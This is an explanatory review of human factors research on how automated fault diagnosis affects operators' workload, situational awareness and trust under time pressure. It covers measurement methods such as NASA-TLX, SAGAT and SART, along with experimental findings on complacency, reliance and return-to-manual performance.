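# How automated diagnosis affects operators' workload, situational awareness and trust under time pressure

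## What are workload, situational awareness and trust, and how are they measured?

Automated diagnosis is software that infers the cause of a fault from system data and reports it to an operator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and spacecraft crews all use some form of it, because one failure in a complex system can set off many alarms at once and leave little time to find the cause. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, want to know whether it helps operators deal with faults and how it affects the operators themselves. They describe its effects on operators mainly in terms of mental workload, situational awareness and trust.

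An alarm sounds in a chemical plant because the pressure reading in a cooling loop is falling. Beside the alarm, the diagnostic software lists a leak beyond valve 12 as the cause. If the leak is real, the operator has about a minute to shut the valve and bring in a backup supply before the reactor overheats. But a failing pressure sensor would give the same reading, and shutting the valve would then interrupt cooling that was working. The operator can tell which it is from the level in the coolant tank, which drops only if there is a leak. That level is shown on another screen, and finding and interpreting it takes perhaps fifteen seconds.

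Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Under time pressure, the operator has to read the display, recall the procedure and keep an eye on the rest of the plant. A ready-made diagnosis should lower the load, because the operator no longer has to work out the cause. If the operator has to check the diagnosis, that adds back some of the load.

Situational awareness is perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), a study of air traffic controllers, quotes her at the start. In the plant, an operator with good awareness notices that the pressure is dropping while the tank level holds steady, recognises a sensor fault,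 and expects the reactor temperature to stay normal. The diagnosis on the screen supplies the understanding, so an operator can adopt it without having perceived the readings behind it.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the aid will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the operator does with the aid, such as accepting its diagnosis with or without checking. The two often go together, but an operator who doubts the software may still shut the valve because a minute seems too short for anything else, and one who trusts it may still look at the tank level because the plant's procedures require it. Verification means checking an automated diagnosis against the raw system data, such as the tank level, before acting on it. A commission error means following automated advice that is wrong, such as shutting the valve when only the sensor has failed.

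Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the aid's reliability. High trust is well calibrated if the software names the right cause in 95 faults out of 100, but not if it does so in only 60. Even with well-calibrated trust, an operator who accepts every diagnosis from the more reliable software will follow five wrong ones in 100 faults. Following a wrong diagnosis, known as a commission error, is therefore not on its own evidence of misplaced trust, and researchers need to measure trust separately from behaviour to claim overtrust.

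### Where diagnosis sits among the stages of automation

Diagnosis is only one of the jobs that software can take over from an operator. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put forward a framework for designing automated systems that sorts automation by the stage of human information processing it supports or replaces:

- Acquiring information: the software gathers and filters data, and in the plant it draws attention to the falling pressure.
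- Analysing information: the software combines several readings into an assessment. Automated diagnosis belongs here, at the second stage.
- Selecting an action: the software recommends shutting valve 12.
- Carrying out the action: the software shuts the valve.

The automation's authority can vary within each stage. A diagnostic aid might list four possible causes and leave the choice to the operator, or it might display only one. Software that selects actions might offer several, or pick one and proceed unless the operator vetoes it. The stages are also partly independent, so diagnosis can be fully automated while the operator alone chooses the response.

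Degree of automation combines these two dimensions to rank how much of the work automation does, based on the stages it covers and its authority within each. The ranking gives an order but doesn't measure the distance between ranks. An aid that names one cause ranks higher than one that lists four, and an aid that names a cause and recommends a remedy ranks higher still. Some pairs can't be ranked because stages and authority have no common unit. One example is a very authoritative diagnosis with no recommendation and a tentative recommendation based on a weak diagnosis. Many products that their makers call diagnostic also recommend an action, so an experiment on such a product tests two stages at once. This matters because pooled results on degree of automation suggest that the drawbacks grow at about the boundary between diagnosis and recommendation.

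Researchers also vary the aid's transparency, which is how far it shows the reasons, evidence and uncertainty behind its diagnosis. The plant's software would be more transparent if it plotted the tank level beside its diagnosis and gave the chance of a sensor fault. Researchers also observe return-to-manual performance, which is how well an operator does the task unaided after the automation stops working.

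### Workload: ratings and second tasks

Mental workload has no agreed definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that counted 68. Some authors define workload by the demands of the task, others by the effort of the person. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes the most common general idea as a relation between the mental resources a task requires and those a person can supply. On that view, the same alarm imposes a heavier workload on a tired operator than on a rested one.

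Workload is most often measured with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) derived it from ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The operator rates six scales from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, the operator also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from zero to five.

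Suppose the plant operator gives 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 90 for temporal demand, 40 for performance, 70 for effort and 50 for frustration. (The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low number there means that the operator felt successful.) In the paired choices, temporal demand wins five times, mental demand four, effort three, performance two, frustration one and physical demand none. The workload score is then

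(5 × 90 + 4 × 80 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 50 + 0 × 10) / 15 = 74.

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, a version called Raw TLX. The same answers then give about 57. Neither version is clearly better at detecting real differences. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues report that the raw version is now recommended. Either version works within a single experiment, but a weighted score from one study is not directly comparable with a raw score from another.

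Two of the six scales need particular care in research on diagnosis under time pressure. For temporal demand, operators rate how rushed they felt, so a shorter deadline raises the total almost by definition, with or without an aid. For performance, they rate how well they think the task went, so an aid that supplies the right answer can lower the workload score by making them feel successful, even if the task was as mentally demanding as before. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the six scales separately, as Hart found many studies did.

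Individual scores are also hard to interpret. Hart doubted that anyone was close to a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores centred on 42 but differed between fields. They also cite two samples of people who only waited, yet scored 12.0 and 14.8, and evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. If they do, a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Operators also give one rating afterwards for a whole period, and it is unclear how much the peak, average and accumulated total of their momentary workload each contribute to it. If the fault takes up one minute of a half-hour session, an aid could greatly reduce peak workload but barely change the rating.

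A secondary task measures workload during the fault, without relying on the operator's memory or opinion. The operator does a second, less important job alongside the main one, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little spare mental capacity. However, this capacity probably isn't a single pool. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do perceiving and acting. This is why a driver can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones. A secondary task that relies on hearing may therefore miss much of the visual load from a crowded display. The secondary task also uses some of the capacity it is meant to measure, and an operator with only a minute to prevent a reactor accident can reasonably ignore it.

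Researchers also record heart activity, brain activity and pupil size, but the various measures often don't rise and fall together. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained university students to play reactor operators in a simplified control room and took both ratings and physiological readings. Noticing changes on the panels was always the hardest of the three jobs and produced the highest workload, but for some tasks workload and performance diverged. This can happen when people hold their performance steady by trying harder. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, argue that a questionnaire cannot fully capture this kind of self-regulation, and would combine ratings with performance and physiological data. Matthews and colleagues go further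 and suggest that workload ratings may describe how operators perceive themselves and be only loosely connected to how the task affects their mental processing.

### Awareness: frozen screens, phone calls and self-ratings

No measure of situational awareness is as dominant as NASA-TLX is for workload. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that military test programmes commonly require a system to maintain or improve awareness, although there is no single standard way of measuring it. Three methods recur in the research on automation. Durso and colleagues tried all three on the same 12 air traffic control instructors, who averaged nearly 19 years in the profession and each handled simulated traffic in half-hour scenarios.

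In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the information and questions the operator about it. In this study, a laptop beeped, the traffic stopped, and the controller turned away from the radar display to answer. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two named aircraft was lower, and half were about the near future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. The score is the share of correct answers.

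The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses similar questions but doesn't freeze the simulation. The controller's telephone line rang, the experimenter read out a question, and all the displays stayed visible while a timer ran. Because controllers can look up the answer, accuracy is high, so awareness is measured by how quickly they answer. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer the question. SPAM is based on the idea that awareness sometimes consists in knowing where to look. For example, a controller doesn't need to memorise a call sign that is always on the screen.

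This difference matters for automated diagnosis because an operator might accept the leak diagnosis without memorising the tank level, but still be able to find the level at once. That operator would fail a SAGAT question about the level and do well on the same question under SPAM. The methods also change the time pressure in opposite ways, since SAGAT's freeze gives the operator a rest, while SPAM's phone call adds a task when the operator is already busy.

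Durso and colleagues then compared the scores with how well the controllers worked. One performance measure was the number of control actions still outstanding when a scenario ended, where fewer is better. SAGAT answers and a NASA-TLX effort rating together accounted for 74% of the variation in this number. Controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions outstanding, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. The four who did well on the present and poorly on the future had an average of 24 actions outstanding, against 8 for the two with the opposite pattern. The sizes of these effects deserve little weight, because the groups were tiny and the statistical threshold for including a predictor was lenient. But if answers about the present and the future can be related to performance in opposite ways, the choice of questions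 can decide whether an aid appears to help or harm awareness.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has no questions with right answers. R. M. Taylor published it in 1990 for the design of aircrew systems, and operators like it for the same reason that researchers do: it is quick. The aviation safety site SKYbrary, in its entry *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, lists ten ratings on seven-point scales. Three concern the demand on the operator's attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation is). Four concern the supply of attention (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity). Three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation). The sums go into a formula:

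awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose the plant operator, working without an aid, gives ratings that total 15 for understanding, 14 for demand and 16 for supply. The awareness score is 15 − (14 − 16) = 17. The plant then installs automated diagnosis, the situation feels simpler, and the demand rating falls to 10. The score rises to 15 − (10 − 16) = 21, although the operator understands no more than before. If the operator relies on the diagnosis and understanding drops from 15 to 12, the score is still 12 − (10 − 16) = 18, which is higher than it was without the aid.

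The trouble is that demand and supply are what most researchers mean by workload. Only one of the three terms in the formula concerns understanding. Write W for a workload score such as NASA-TLX, and U, D and S for the SART terms. The covariance between the SART score and W, meaning how far they vary together, is then

Cov(SART, W) = Cov(U, W) − Cov(D, W) + Cov(S, W).

SART awareness scores fall as rated demand rises, and ratings of demand nearly always rise with workload. SART scores will therefore nearly always correlate negatively with workload, even if understanding and attentional supply are unrelated to it. In that case, a researcher who uses SART and NASA-TLX together will find that lower workload goes with better awareness, even where the aid has taught the operator nothing. A reported link between workload and awareness is therefore much stronger evidence when the awareness score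 comes from SAGAT, SPAM or the SART understanding ratings alone.

Even the understanding ratings are limited, because people do not know what they have missed. Endsley, quoted in the SKYbrary entry, holds that a self-rating mostly conveys how confident people are in their awareness. An operator who is fully confident in a wrong diagnosis would rate their understanding highly. In the controllers' data, higher self-ratings of understanding went with *more* unfinished work. Durso and colleagues accept that the controllers may have been poor judges of themselves, but also suggest that the controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding of the present, which would fit the SAGAT result.

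### Trust: questionnaires, single ratings and behaviour

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. The best known is the Jian scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Operators rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with 12 statements about a system. Some statements express trust (the system is dependable) and others express distrust (the system is deceptive). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrust statements and then average all 12 scores.

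A twelve-item trust questionnaire takes too long to fill in after every fault, so many experiments use a single rating, such as "how much do you trust the aid?", which the operator can give in seconds. Repeated ratings can show trust falling after a wrong diagnosis and recovering over the next several right ones, changes that one questionnaire at the end would obscure. However, a single rating is noisier than the average of twelve items.

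Neither kind of score measures calibration by itself, because an average of 5.5 on the Jian scale, for example, does not correspond to any particular rate of correct diagnoses. Experimenters can instead ask operators to estimate how many of the aid's last 100 diagnoses were right and compare the estimate with the actual number, or they can vary the aid's reliability and see whether trust changes with it. Reliance is easier to observe, since the simulator records whether an operator accepted a diagnosis and whether they opened the screen with the raw data first. Some experimenters treat the acceptance rate as a measure of trust, but trust and reliance are especially likely to differ under time pressure.

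The case for measuring all three outcomes in the same people is growing. Separate experiments on each outcome cannot show whether the operators who gained on one also lost on another. In *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues recommend combining measures of workload, awareness, teamwork and trust in nuclear control rooms to find where operators are vulnerable to error. A recent study at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, examined how adaptive automation affected workload, awareness and trust in 24 aviators. Its data included workload ratings, task performance, and heart, pupil and eye recordings.

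### Are these scientific constructs at all?

Some researchers think that the difficulties with measurement come from the concepts themselves. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that human factors is prone to folk models, which are roughly everyday explanations under technical names. Their main example is complacency, the idea that operators stop monitoring automation that usually works. They say that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, are hard to falsify, and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. In the chemical plant, an investigator might report that the operator shut the valve wrongly out of complacency and, when asked for evidence of complacency, point out that the operator did not check the tank level. But the failure to check is what complacency was supposed to explain.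 Dekker and Hollnagel want the field to rely less on inferred states of mind and to study the characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman and colleagues defended the concepts of situational awareness, workload and trust in a 2008 reply. They cite many experiments on each, as well as behavioural, physiological and subjective measures supplemented by computational models. They argue that all three concepts are distinct from performance and can be falsified.

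The defenders seem right that experiments can falsify claims about these concepts, and the critics seem right that accident reports can't. A researcher who predicts that operators with a diagnostic aid will answer fewer SAGAT questions about the tank level may well find that they answer just as many. An investigator who finds complacency after an accident has made no prediction that could fail in this way. The controller study also gives the defenders some support, since awareness scores predicted performance beyond what workload ratings did. However, none of the awareness measures predicted how many planted errors the controllers caught when working alone, which favors the critics because it is odd if the measures all capture a single thing called awareness.

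Babaei and colleagues distinguish two views of workload. If it is a hypothetical construct, something real but unobservable, different measures of it should agree. If it is an intervening variable, a convenient summary of the relation between conditions and results, each instrument has its own meaning and cannot replace another. Workload measures have repeatedly failed to converge, which favours the second view, although Babaei and colleagues note that the definitions may just be incomplete. On the second view, an aid that "reduces workload" on NASA-TLX has reduced NASA-TLX ratings, and a secondary task may or may not show the same effect. The ratings may still be useful. Wang and Pinto call workload, awareness and trust hidden states that are hard to define precisely or measure directly, but find them valuable in engineering models of how people and machines perform together.

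The critics still object, and in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) now direct their objection at the widespread view of people as components of work systems. A better questionnaire would not answer this objection, because any score for the operator's state treats the operator as a component with a state of its own. The log of the operator's actions is less open to this objection because it records facts about the work that both sides can use, such as whether the operator opened the tank-level screen, how long they looked at it and what they did next.

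## How do workload, awareness and trust affect one another while an operator handles a fault?

Workload and trust both influence whether an operator checks the software's diagnosis, and checking in turn affects workload, awareness and later trust. Suppose the operator responds to the cooling-loop alarm by shutting valve 12 without opening the tank-level screen. The operator may have trusted the software, or may have been busy with two other alarms. Either way, skipping the check saves fifteen seconds of work, but the operator learns nothing about the tank and loses an early chance to find out that the software was wrong. Most of what researchers know about how workload, awareness and trust interact concerns some part of this cycle.

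### Where the freed attention goes

An aid that names the cause of a fault takes over part of the operator's work. It could raise one operator's awareness and lower another's, depending on how they use the freed attention. An operator who turns to the rest of the plant will know more about it and less about the cooling loop. One who stays with the loop can work out how soon the reactor will overheat, and may end up with better awareness than someone who spent the whole minute looking for the cause.

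Operators may also use some of their attention to watch the aid, and may then feel no reduction in workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, report an apparent example. Seventeen US Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute simulator trials. They had four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of these to automation, which the experimenters set to be about 70% accurate in some trials and 90% in others. A 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a gain of 1.06 points in task score but almost no change in rated workload (a coefficient of −0.059, p = 0.957).

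Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. That is plausible, but the researchers left their eye-tracking recordings out of the analysis, so we don't know where the aviators were looking.

Staying involved in a task seems to help people notice problems. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), describes a 1996 flight simulation in which participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Participants who took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes became substantially better at catching later failures of the automation. The experimenters measured detection, not awareness, so the improvement may have come from renewed awareness of the engines' state or simply from practice at reading the display.

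### How trust turns into reliance

According to Lee and See, operators form beliefs about an aid from experience, hearsay and its displays. These beliefs produce trust, which contributes to an intention to rely on the aid, and operators act on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape the intention, and a shortage of time can prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to engage it. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour will therefore mistake some effects of workload for effects of trust.

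They also add two ideas to calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when the aid's capability changes, so an operator whose trust barely changes when accuracy drops from 95% to 60% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the aid, or to its capability at a particular time. If the plant's software diagnoses pumps well and sensors badly, an operator with the same level of trust in every diagnosis will check too many of the pump diagnoses and too few of the sensor ones.

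Some of the main evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with it for a doctorate supervised by Neville Moray. Operators chose between automatic and manual control, and rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In the first experiment, trust took time to respond to faults, with the effect of each fault spread over several trials. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe this. In its simplest form it is

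τ dT/dt = T* − T,

where T is the operator's present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the automation went on performing as it does now, and τ is a time constant. Trust covers about 63% of the remaining distance to T* in each period of length τ. Take an operator whose trust stands at 8 out of 10 when the software gets worse, and suppose that trust would eventually settle at 4. If τ is three faults long, trust will still be about 5.5 after three more faults. So even an operator who learns steadily from experience will overtrust an aid for a while after it deteriorates, and distrust it for a while after it improves.

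In the second experiment, operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tended to use automatic control. A time-series model based on the trust and self-confidence ratings accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults. Lee and Moray published the time-series analysis in 1994.

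Those figures are very high for a model of human behaviour, but trust does not explain all of the model's success. The model also includes self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation, and, like others of its type, it uses earlier values to predict the next one. Part of its success therefore comes from inertia, since people who have been running a pump by hand tend to keep doing so.

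This inertia can be dangerous. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance affected their ability to control the plant by hand. They kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Operators can evidently misjudge their own abilities as well as the automation's, and better calibrated trust in the automation would not by itself correct how they judge themselves.

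In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), participants could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a human partner, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was related to delegation in the same way for both, but more weakly for the supposed human. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible for what automation does, but share responsibility with a colleague.

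These results apply less certainly to diagnosis. An operator who switches off an automatic pump controller can no longer see how well it works, which Lee and See think may be one reason why trust does not fully recover when such automation improves. A diagnosis stays on the screen whether or not the operator acts on it, so a sceptical operator can still see when the aid is right. Patton (2023), in *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, distinguishes automation that people can turn on and off from automation that is always present. A small body of research suggests that trust and self-confidence together influence whether people use the first kind, while accuracy and task difficulty do not. How much people depend on the second kind is influenced by its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience. Many diagnostic aids are always on, so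 a model of how operators use them probably needs more than trust and self-confidence.

### Why busy operators check less

Lee's fourth experiment comes closest to measuring verification, because it recorded which information the operators used. They monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. If that holds for diagnosis, an operator who trusts the software checks less, which saves work but also means looking at the readings less.

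Competing work can reduce checking too. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and on automation bias, which had developed separately. Automation bias is using an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads to commission errors and to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Operators have limited attention, and they most readily take it away from an automated task because somebody or something else seems to be handling it.

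If this account is right, complacency should appear when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and the review found it under those conditions. Lee and See describe two experiments. In one, people who had several other tasks besides monitoring highly reliable automation often missed its failures. In the other, people who only monitored the automation caught almost all of them. The multitask result held up when the researchers repeated it with experienced pilots and with rarer failures. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

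The attentional account partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the concept of complacency, because it makes a prediction that could fail. If the same operators use the same aid without their other tasks, they should catch more of its errors. It is harder to decide what counts as an error of attention under this account. An operator can open the tank-level screen while thinking about another alarm and take in very little, but the log will still record a check.

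Moray argued in 2003 that a missed failure is weak evidence of complacency unless the researcher can also say how often the operator should have checked the aid. Each check of a reliable aid takes attention that the operator could use elsewhere, so the best policy is to check infrequently, and an operator who follows it will occasionally miss a failure. Under a short deadline, each check takes up a larger share of the available time, which should push the best policy further towards accepting the diagnosis.

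### When reported trust does not predict use

If workload can change reliance without changing trust, trust ratings should sometimes predict operators' behaviour poorly, as they did in the Army experiment. The aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation before the trials, and the Jian scale after each one. General propensity predicted trust in this automation, with a coefficient of 1.38 (standard error 0.64, p = 0.047). Neither measure predicted how long the aviators left automation engaged (all p > 0.48).

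Ranes and colleagues also distinguished delegation, in which aviators started the automation on their own initiative, from compliance, in which they started it after an on-screen prompt that appeared when their performance dropped below a threshold. Neither general propensity to trust nor trust in this automation was detectably related to delegation (p = 0.738 and 0.990, respectively) or compliance (p = 0.716 and 0.386). Making the automation 90% accurate instead of 70% did not detectably change how much the aviators used it either.

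The job did predict delegation. Each job came up in 68 trials (17 aviators with four trials each). The aviators delegated resource management in 59 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. System monitoring is the closest of the four to fault detection, so the aviators were either least willing to hand over the work that most resembles automated diagnosis or had least need to.

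Workload ratings were higher where aviators complied with prompts, averaging 20.8 compared with 15.9 where they did not, and the relationship held under a statistical method suited to outcomes with little variation (p = 0.036). Busy people seem to accept help when it is offered. The causal direction is uncertain, though, because the experimenters varied only the order of easy and hard periods, and that order had no detectable effect on the use of automation. Dealing with a prompt might also raise workload a little. Delegation was more strongly associated with total time on automation (0.309) than compliance was (0.193), partly because time on automation begins when an aviator engages it.

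The null results for trust need even more caution. Ranes and colleagues give p-values for them without coefficients, so readers can't tell how large an effect the data allow, and it could be large. With 17 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation between general propensity to trust and use of the automation only if that correlation is at least about 0.63. The repeated ratings of trust in this automation provide somewhat more information, but they come from the same 17 aviators.

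Poor questionnaires are another possible reason for weak prediction. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, cite a survey which found that researchers had not validated most of the trust questionnaires in use, and a comparison in which two validated ones captured distinct perceptions. This concern applies less to an established scale like Jian's. For a dissertation on simulated airport security, Drzakowski ran a much larger experiment, in which 253 undergraduates could choose to use an automatic screener to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Trust did relate to behaviour there, both to whether the students used the screener and to whether they monitored it for errors. The students had one visual search to do, while the aviators had four competing jobs. Trust may influence behaviour more when workload doesn't already determine it, although no one has tested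 that explanation by comparing these two groups directly.

### How noticing errors corrects trust

Awareness affects trust through whether the operator notices that a diagnosis is wrong. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the first stage of trust as building an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. An operator who understands when an aid goes wrong can work around it. Lee and See review findings that fit this account. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault of constant size, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

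But the operator needs to see the errors first, and checking less hides them. Let e be the share of diagnoses that are wrong and v the share that the operator checks. Suppose that the operator discovers errors only by checking, checks at random, and assumes that every unchecked diagnosis was right. The aid's apparent reliability is then

1 − v × e.

If 10 diagnoses in 100 are wrong, an operator who checks all 100 will correctly judge the software to be 90% reliable. An operator who checks only 30 will find about three errors and, by counting the unchecked diagnoses as correct, may conclude that the software is 97% reliable. If the operator then checks only 10 because the software seems reliable, its apparent reliability rises to 99%, although the software has not changed. The operator could avoid this by counting errors only among the checked diagnoses (three in 30 is still 10%), but people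 seldom keep such records in a control room.

This is a simple version of the closed loop that Lee and See describe, in which operators monitor highly trusted automation less, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because someone who distrusts automation does not use it and so may never see that it works. Small initial differences can then grow until one operator relies on the automation nearly all the time and another, with the same equipment, hardly at all.

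Real operators can also learn that a diagnosis was wrong without checking it. They may find out when the remedy fails, and the operator who shut valve 12 for no reason would eventually see the mistake in the reactor temperature. Trust also tends to depend most on a system's worst behaviour, so one such episode can undo trust that grew over a long period. Wrong diagnoses that happen to do no harm are harder to discover, because nothing in the plant contradicts them.

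### What operators' states predict when automation fails

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed recent attempt to connect workload, awareness and trust with performance, in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 university students on simulated air traffic control, where the main difficulty was spotting pairs of aircraft that would come too close. For half the students, a lower degree of automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to decide whether they would conflict, much as a diagnostic aid lists candidate diagnoses. For the other half, a higher degree of automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. In each group, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, which the students had to find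 and resolve unaided.

Students with the higher degree of automation trusted it considerably more than those with the lower degree. They resolved about as many of the conflicts that the automation missed, but took about 12 seconds longer to do so. The ratings taken during the task do not support the explanation that greater trust made them slower.

Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and task engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used these ratings to examine both what sort of person struggles and when a given person does. For the first question they used a between-person score, which is a student's own average minus the average of the whole sample. For the second they used a within-person score, which is the mean of the student's last two ratings before a failure minus that student's own average. For example, a student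 who averages 5 for workload in a sample that averages 4 has a between-person score of +1. If the student gives ratings of 6 and 7 just before a failure, the within-person score is +1.5.

With both degrees of automation combined, the within-person scores were more informative. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1) would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40. Between students, only fatigue mattered, and the odds were lower by a factor of 1.13 for each point above the sample average. None of these scores predicted how quickly the students responded.

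A one-point rise in trust, on the other hand, multiplied the odds of resolving a missed conflict by 1.36. In 2022, however, Griffiths's team had found that 102 students who used only the higher degree of automation were slower to take over after their trust had risen. Among those who already trusted the automation most, takeover slowed by nearly ten seconds for each one-point rise in trust.

The two results are not exact opposites, because the earlier one concerned speed and the later one success. When Griffiths and colleagues repeated the 2022 condition in 2025, trust had no detectable effect on either measure. The positive effect was significant on its own only with the lower degree of automation (a factor of 1.54), but a formal comparison gave no evidence that the effects of operator state depended on the degree of automation. Griffiths and colleagues' explanation is that trust can reflect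 how well operators predict what automation will do. A student who has learned what the highlighting covers might report more trust and also know where to look for what it misses. That would be calibration, but a run of easy traffic could equally raise trust and make the next failure easier to handle.

Combining four states, two outcomes and two kinds of score produces many comparisons, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance. The workload finding seems more reliable than the trust finding because it appeared with both degrees of automation, although the 2022 experiment found no effect of workload. It also fits the attentional account better than it fits the common worry that automation makes people miss failures by giving them too little to do.

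### Which links rest on experiments

The evidence that faults lower trust is firm, because researchers introduced faults into simulated plants and trust ratings fell. Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned students to their automation, so its effects on trust and recovery speed are also causal. Researchers also deliberately imposed the ten-minute return to manual control and the extra tasks in studies of complacency, but the people who had extra tasks and those who only monitored were in separate experiments.

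The effect of trust on behaviour is harder to establish. Lee's operators watched untrusted controllers more closely, perhaps because they didn't trust them, but a controller that has just gone wrong attracts attention anyway. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter has to change what people believe about an aid without changing the aid. A 1995 experiment on alarms, which Lee and See describe, came close. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowdown. This is good evidence that beliefs about reliability affect reliance, at least for simple warnings, although the experiment manipulated belief and not trust, the attitude built on it.

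The evidence linking high workload to the aviators' compliance is only correlational, as is the evidence linking the students' failures to the states that preceded them. The evidence on awareness is the weakest. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure it because doing so would have lengthened and interrupted the task, and Ranes and colleagues did not report it. The claim that skipped checks reduce awareness, and that poorer awareness then leads to misplaced trust, is therefore mostly inferred from what operators looked at and which failures they caught.

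## What does time pressure change?

In the cooling-loop example, time is short because the reactor will overheat in about a minute. Operators can feel just as rushed when three alarms sound together, or when a wrong move would be very expensive. Studies often mix these situations, but a deadline, competing tasks and high stakes have different effects on whether operators check a diagnosis.

A deadline limits how many checks the operator can make. Some automation creates a deadline by acting unless the operator vetoes it within a set interval. When other tasks compete for attention, the operator can still check a diagnosis, but doing so delays the other work. High stakes give the operator a reason to check more carefully, because a wrong diagnosis would do more harm, but they also cause stress. According to *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf,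 2023), competing tasks and time limits take up mental capacity that people need when deciding whether to rely on automation, while high stress can shift them from deliberate to intuitive decisions.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested financial stakes and time limits separately. About 300 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from software. They normally earned a 50-cent bonus for each right answer. When they also stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong one, they took 40% longer over their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus, they did slightly worse and took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 when there was no limit. The timer on the screen therefore made them hurry more than the limit required.

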